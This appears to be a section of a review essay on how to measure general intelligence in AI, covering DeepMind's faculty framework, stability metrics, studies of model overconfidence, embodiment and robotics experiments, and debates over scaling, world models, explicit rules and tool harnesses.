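The instructions in these tests must not reveal what the model has to notice or remember. If a prompt tells the model to look for hidden conditions, for example, the test can't show whether it would have looked for them without being told. As on CORE-100, the tests also need matching cases in which nothing is wrong.

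Earlier experiments cover parts of this list. CORE-100's paired scenarios test noticing, and the two-call experiments show how well models do when researchers choose and order the skills for them. Even a model that passed all five tests separately might fail a job that required several of these abilities at once.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives a broader list that divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones.

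Metacognition is a system's knowledge, monitoring and control of its own thinking. It includes estimating how likely an answer is to be right, noticing errors and changing strategy to correct them. Executive functions include planning, keeping a goal in view and suppressing a habitual response, such as recommending a walk because the trip is short. Four of the five requirements fall mainly under metacognition and executive functions, neither of which has a separate heading in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework.

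To score a system, Burnell and colleagues would give it private tasks for each faculty and calculate the percentage of people it outperforms. Those people would be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools. Using one sample for all the tasks avoids the mismatched human baselines in the jaggedness example.

Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system above the human median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. This is true for each faculty separately, but not for all ten together. If the faculties were unrelated, a system exactly at the median on each would match only about one person in 1,000 on all ten (0.5¹⁰). Human abilities are correlated, so the true share would be higher, though still below half.

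The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems. Nobody can yet fully profile a real one, because good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues also accept that researchers have yet to show how a weakness in each faculty affects real work.

### Abilities that support one another

A single round of tests cannot show whether a system's abilities hold up when conditions change. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) therefore borrows the idea of a homeostatic property cluster from the philosophy of science. Members of a species share many traits, and mechanisms such as reproduction and common ancestry keep those traits together. Reynolds argues that general intelligence likewise consists of abilities plus the mechanisms that keep them together under strain. For example, someone whose working memory suffers under stress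 can direct their attention more carefully or rely on what they already know.

Reynolds proposes three measures of this stability. Profile stability compares a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses before and after a disturbance, such as a smaller context window or reworded questions. Durable learning is the share of newly taught material that the system retains one, three and seven days later, in a fresh session without tools or notes. Error decay measures how well it corrects itself over several attempts at a task:

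error decay = I × (1 − B)

I is the fall in the error rate from the first attempt to the last, divided by the error rate on the first attempt. B is the sum of all increases in the error rate divided by the sum of all changes, up or down. Suppose the error rate over five attempts is 80%, 50%, 60%, 30% and 20%. Then I is 60/80 (0.75), B is 10/80 (0.125), and the result is about 0.66.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three measures, so a system with 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 would get 0.54, compared with an ordinary average of 0.67. The scale for profile stability needs a small fix, because a system whose strengths changed at random, leaving its new profile unrelated to the old one, would still score 0.5.

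Reynolds also objects to weighting all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' abilities equally, because a system that retains nothing lacks something essential. But his example weights give long-term memory storage only 7%, less than the 10% it gets under equal weighting. These weights would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to about 64%, even though the model scored zero for storage. The stability measures express his argument much better, but so far he has illustrated them only with invented figures.

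### Whether models know when they will fail

Someone who can tell they are likely to fail can ask for help or turn down the job. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most models' estimates were still better than chance at separating the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't.

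Predicting an overall success rate and predicting which tasks will succeed are different abilities. A model that solves half its tasks and always predicts 50% is right on average, but its predictions don't distinguish the tasks it will solve from those it will fail. A model that predicts 95% for every task it solves and 80% for every task it fails is far too confident, but its estimates separate the two groups perfectly. A user who knew about the second model's overconfidence could correct for it, but no correction would make the first model's estimates useful for choosing tasks.

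To see whether models act on their estimates, Barkan and colleagues offered them nine programming contracts in a row. A model could accept or decline each one, and it gained $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. If p is the chance of success, the expected gain from accepting is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so it pays to accept only when p is above 0.5. The researchers chose contracts that a model had a 50% chance of being able to complete. Accepting all of them would therefore earn nothing on average, while perfect judgement would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

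The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. A model that puts its chance of success at 70% when it is really 40% expects to gain 40 cents but loses 20 cents on average. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its choices as failures accumulated, and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious about accepting contracts but no better at telling which ones it could complete.

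Starting work on a task does not always improve a model's estimate of whether it will succeed. Barkan and colleagues had ten models update their estimates after every tool call on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software repairs that OpenAI later audited. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Reasoning models did no better than the others. The benchmark's tests reject some correct solutions, which may account for some of the apparent overconfidence but would not explain why confidence grew during a task.

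The newest models in that study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later experiments found the same problem. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini agents reviewing their own finished work predicted a success rate of 77% when the true rate was 22%. Asking agents to look for bugs tended to give the most accurate estimates, but even those were too high. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) asked models for estimates before they began terminal tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points because the models lowered their estimates by less than their success rates fell.

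People are overconfident too. Barkan and colleagues cite a study by Cash and colleagues in which models were typically at least as good as people at predicting their own accuracy on trivia and on interpreting drawings. People and models may differ more clearly when evidence is poor. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus describe a comparison in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was mixed, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while models tended to give a firm rating even when the prompt pointed out the uncertainty.

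### The claim that general intelligence is already here

In a *Nature* comment published in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that, despite such shortcomings, language models are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. As Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarises their case, we do not expect a person to be infallible or to master every subject before we call them intelligent, so we should not expect it of a machine, and a machine need not think as people do. Chen and colleagues describe three levels of evidence, from lowest to highest: adequate conversation; expert performance, which includes Olympiad gold medals and competent practical reasoning; and revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve. They conclude that leading models meet the first two.

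This case is weakest on practical reasoning. Leading models differed considerably in selectivity on CORE-100, so the answer may depend on the model.

Chen and colleagues also deny that intelligence requires autonomy. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they compare models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. Such an oracle would not have to keep a goal for six months or repair its own work. Chen and colleagues could therefore be right about general intelligence even if no model had integrated competence.

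Several critics, including Salvaggio (2026) in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, object to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. In the discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin points out that a large enough table of ready-made answers could handle any typed conversation without being intelligent. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that token prediction already explains what models do, so nobody needs to infer intelligence as well. No machine could count as intelligent by that standard, because a machine's behaviour always follows from how it works. The training objective also explains less than Vannacci suggests, since researchers at Anthropic had to trace Claude's internal activity to find out how it adds 36 and 59.

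Marcus and his co-authors raise a more testable objection. They say "general intelligence" originally meant robust competence in new and varied conditions, and that models still depend on people to set up, check and correct their work. If a leading model passed expert exams but did worse than most adults on private tests of everyday reasoning, that would count against Chen and colleagues' position.

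*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI should not be held to the standard of humans' seemingly even competence, because people are not general either and simply don't notice their blind spots. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that a human brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The paper replies that real people have little of any of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. It concludes that AI should specialise. Specialisation suits a job within one field, but when a job needs several specialists, someone still has to decide which one to use and whether the result makes sense.

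### Bodies, needs and a self

Researchers who think that models lack something disagree about what it is. In her Yale Review essay on jaggedness, Melanie Mitchell starts from how people learn. They seek information, intervene in the world and care about what happens to them and to others. A language model has no body, no desires of its own and no concept of self. Mitchell's main evidence is jaggedness, which she takes to show that any internal world models these systems have are unlike ours. But uneven training data could produce the same errors, and nobody has shown that a body or needs would prevent them.

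Chen and colleagues reply that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Will Conner, a commenter at Daily Nous, finds the comparison unfair because Hawking had a body. He understands the argument for embodiment to be about receiving feedback from one's surroundings and adapting to it, which does not require any particular set of limbs.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested how well general chat models with no robotics training could control a body. Claude models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and others controlled several simulated robots and a real four-legged one. They mostly failed when they had to direct every movement. Claude Mythos Preview did best at using camera images and force readings to move a simulated arm through kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove, but it completed only 5.5% of them. No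 model got a humanoid robot to stand up from the ground. These results are generous because the researchers paused the simulation while the models worked out each move. Controlling the legged robots in real time would take about 83 decisions a second, and the models managed fewer than one.

Language models did much better when a separately trained controller moved the robot's legs and they only chose the speed and direction. On eleven navigation tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 and Claude Opus 4.6 about 40. The models had the most trouble keeping track of where the robot was. None could walk the real robot once around an office corridor. In another trial, Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and steered the robot toward the door until someone stopped it.

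Newer models were generally better, but not at everything. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6 at correcting an incomplete turn, but on a course with invisible walls it scored 3% to Opus 4.6's 15%. On simple control problems such as balancing a pendulum, newer models improved mostly by learning from failed attempts, and their first attempts were hardly better. When models had to plan a whole route in advance from a map, Mythos Preview did well on an easy course after one practice run. On a longer course, neither it nor Opus 4.7 succeeded even after twenty practice runs.

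So models can learn something useful about the physical world without a body, though their trouble with position fits Mitchell's view. Her view would be hard to defend if a model without a body or needs became as reliable as people in everyday decisions. It would also count against her view if long training in a robot body left a model's everyday mistakes unchanged.

### More training or a different kind of model

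The robotics results are good evidence for simply continuing to broaden and scale up training. Berman and colleagues' overall score, which excludes the navigation tasks, rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview without any training in robotics. Sutskever argued in 2023 that a network has to learn about the world to predict text about it accurately. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, reports that many weaknesses from 2024 and early 2025 have already disappeared, and quotes the economist Alex Imas as saying that "the valleys in the technology are closing".

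*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises François Chollet's objection that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can improve with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason. If several generations of models improved on everything developers had trained them on but made no progress on private tasks from unfamiliar fields, that would be strong evidence that training on more of everything is not enough.

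Chollet favours systems that build a small program for each new problem and check it against examples. Leading models' early failures on ARC-AGI-3 supported his view, but GPT-6 Astra's later success seriously challenges the view that language models could not learn such games. It would be stronger evidence against Chollet if a model learned private games of an unfamiliar kind as quickly as people do.

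Yann LeCun wants systems to learn a world model, which predicts the result of each possible action, and use it to plan. In 2022, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would "never approximate human intelligence". The failures on the long robot course support his view, since planning a route in advance requires predicting where each command will lead. However, current models also learn from images and from practice with tools, so they are no longer trained on language alone. LeCun's approach has also not yet produced a system with a chatbot's range of abilities. If an ordinary language model could reliably plan long, unfamiliar routes at the first attempt, the case for a new architecture would be much weaker.

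### Explicit knowledge and rules

Vinay Chaudhri and Gary Marcus think AI needs explicit knowledge, such as facts and rules that a program can look up and apply. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) cites an argument by Marcus and Ernest Davis that recognising statistical patterns is not enough to combine familiar parts reliably in new ways. An explicit rule works the same way every time. The best evidence comes from systems that combine pattern recognition with explicit rules, such as those that did much better on TravelPlanner once programs checked their plans.

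Someone has to write those rules, though, and everyday life is full of exceptions. Adding more rules also doesn't solve the frame problem, because the program still has to find the relevant one.

If a model that learned only from examples recognised hidden constraints as reliably as people do, across many new areas of life, that would be evidence against the need for explicit rules. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on CORE-100 is a step in that direction. *What General Intelligence Requires* warns against reading too much into such scores, because existing benchmarks do not cover everything that general intelligence needs. This caution is reasonable, but those who raise it should also say which tests would satisfy them.

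### Joining models, tools and memory

A model may not need every ability itself if the software around it can supply the missing ones. OpenAI's context management had this effect on ARC-AGI-3, and Berman and colleagues found something similar with robots. They gave models a cursor that the models could place on a camera image to learn what object was there and how far away it was. Mythos Preview's success rate on ten robot-arm tasks rose from 6% to 32%. A compass reading improved navigation in every model they tried it on, but depth maps made little difference.

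Burnell and colleagues think evaluators should judge such a system as a whole, including its built-in tools, since the human brain has specialised parts too. They acknowledge the awkward consequence that a model would seem to become more intelligent whenever someone improved its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, describe human intelligence as social and collective, so a model without any support may be the wrong thing to compare with a person at work.

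The main difficulty is that adding a capable part can make the whole system worse. Berman and colleagues paired language models with MolmoAct, a network trained to turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. The language model could accept, change or replace each movement that MolmoAct proposed. On the standard kitchen tasks, every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models because it too often overruled proposals that would have worked. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do, Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share of attempts. Such a system therefore needs good judgement about when to trust each part, which is one of the abilities the software was supposed to supply.

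Reynolds suggests gradually taking a tool away to check whether it extends an ability or hides the lack of one. In his invented example, two systems score 80% with full support. As the support is reduced and then removed, one falls to 70% and then 65%, and the other to 45% and then 20%. He regards only the first as having the ability. This seems too strict for tools that will always be available, since an accountant without a spreadsheet would also get much less done. A more useful test would freeze the supporting software before giving the system unfamiliar jobs. If engineers had to redesign that software for each job, they would be supplying the integrated competence.
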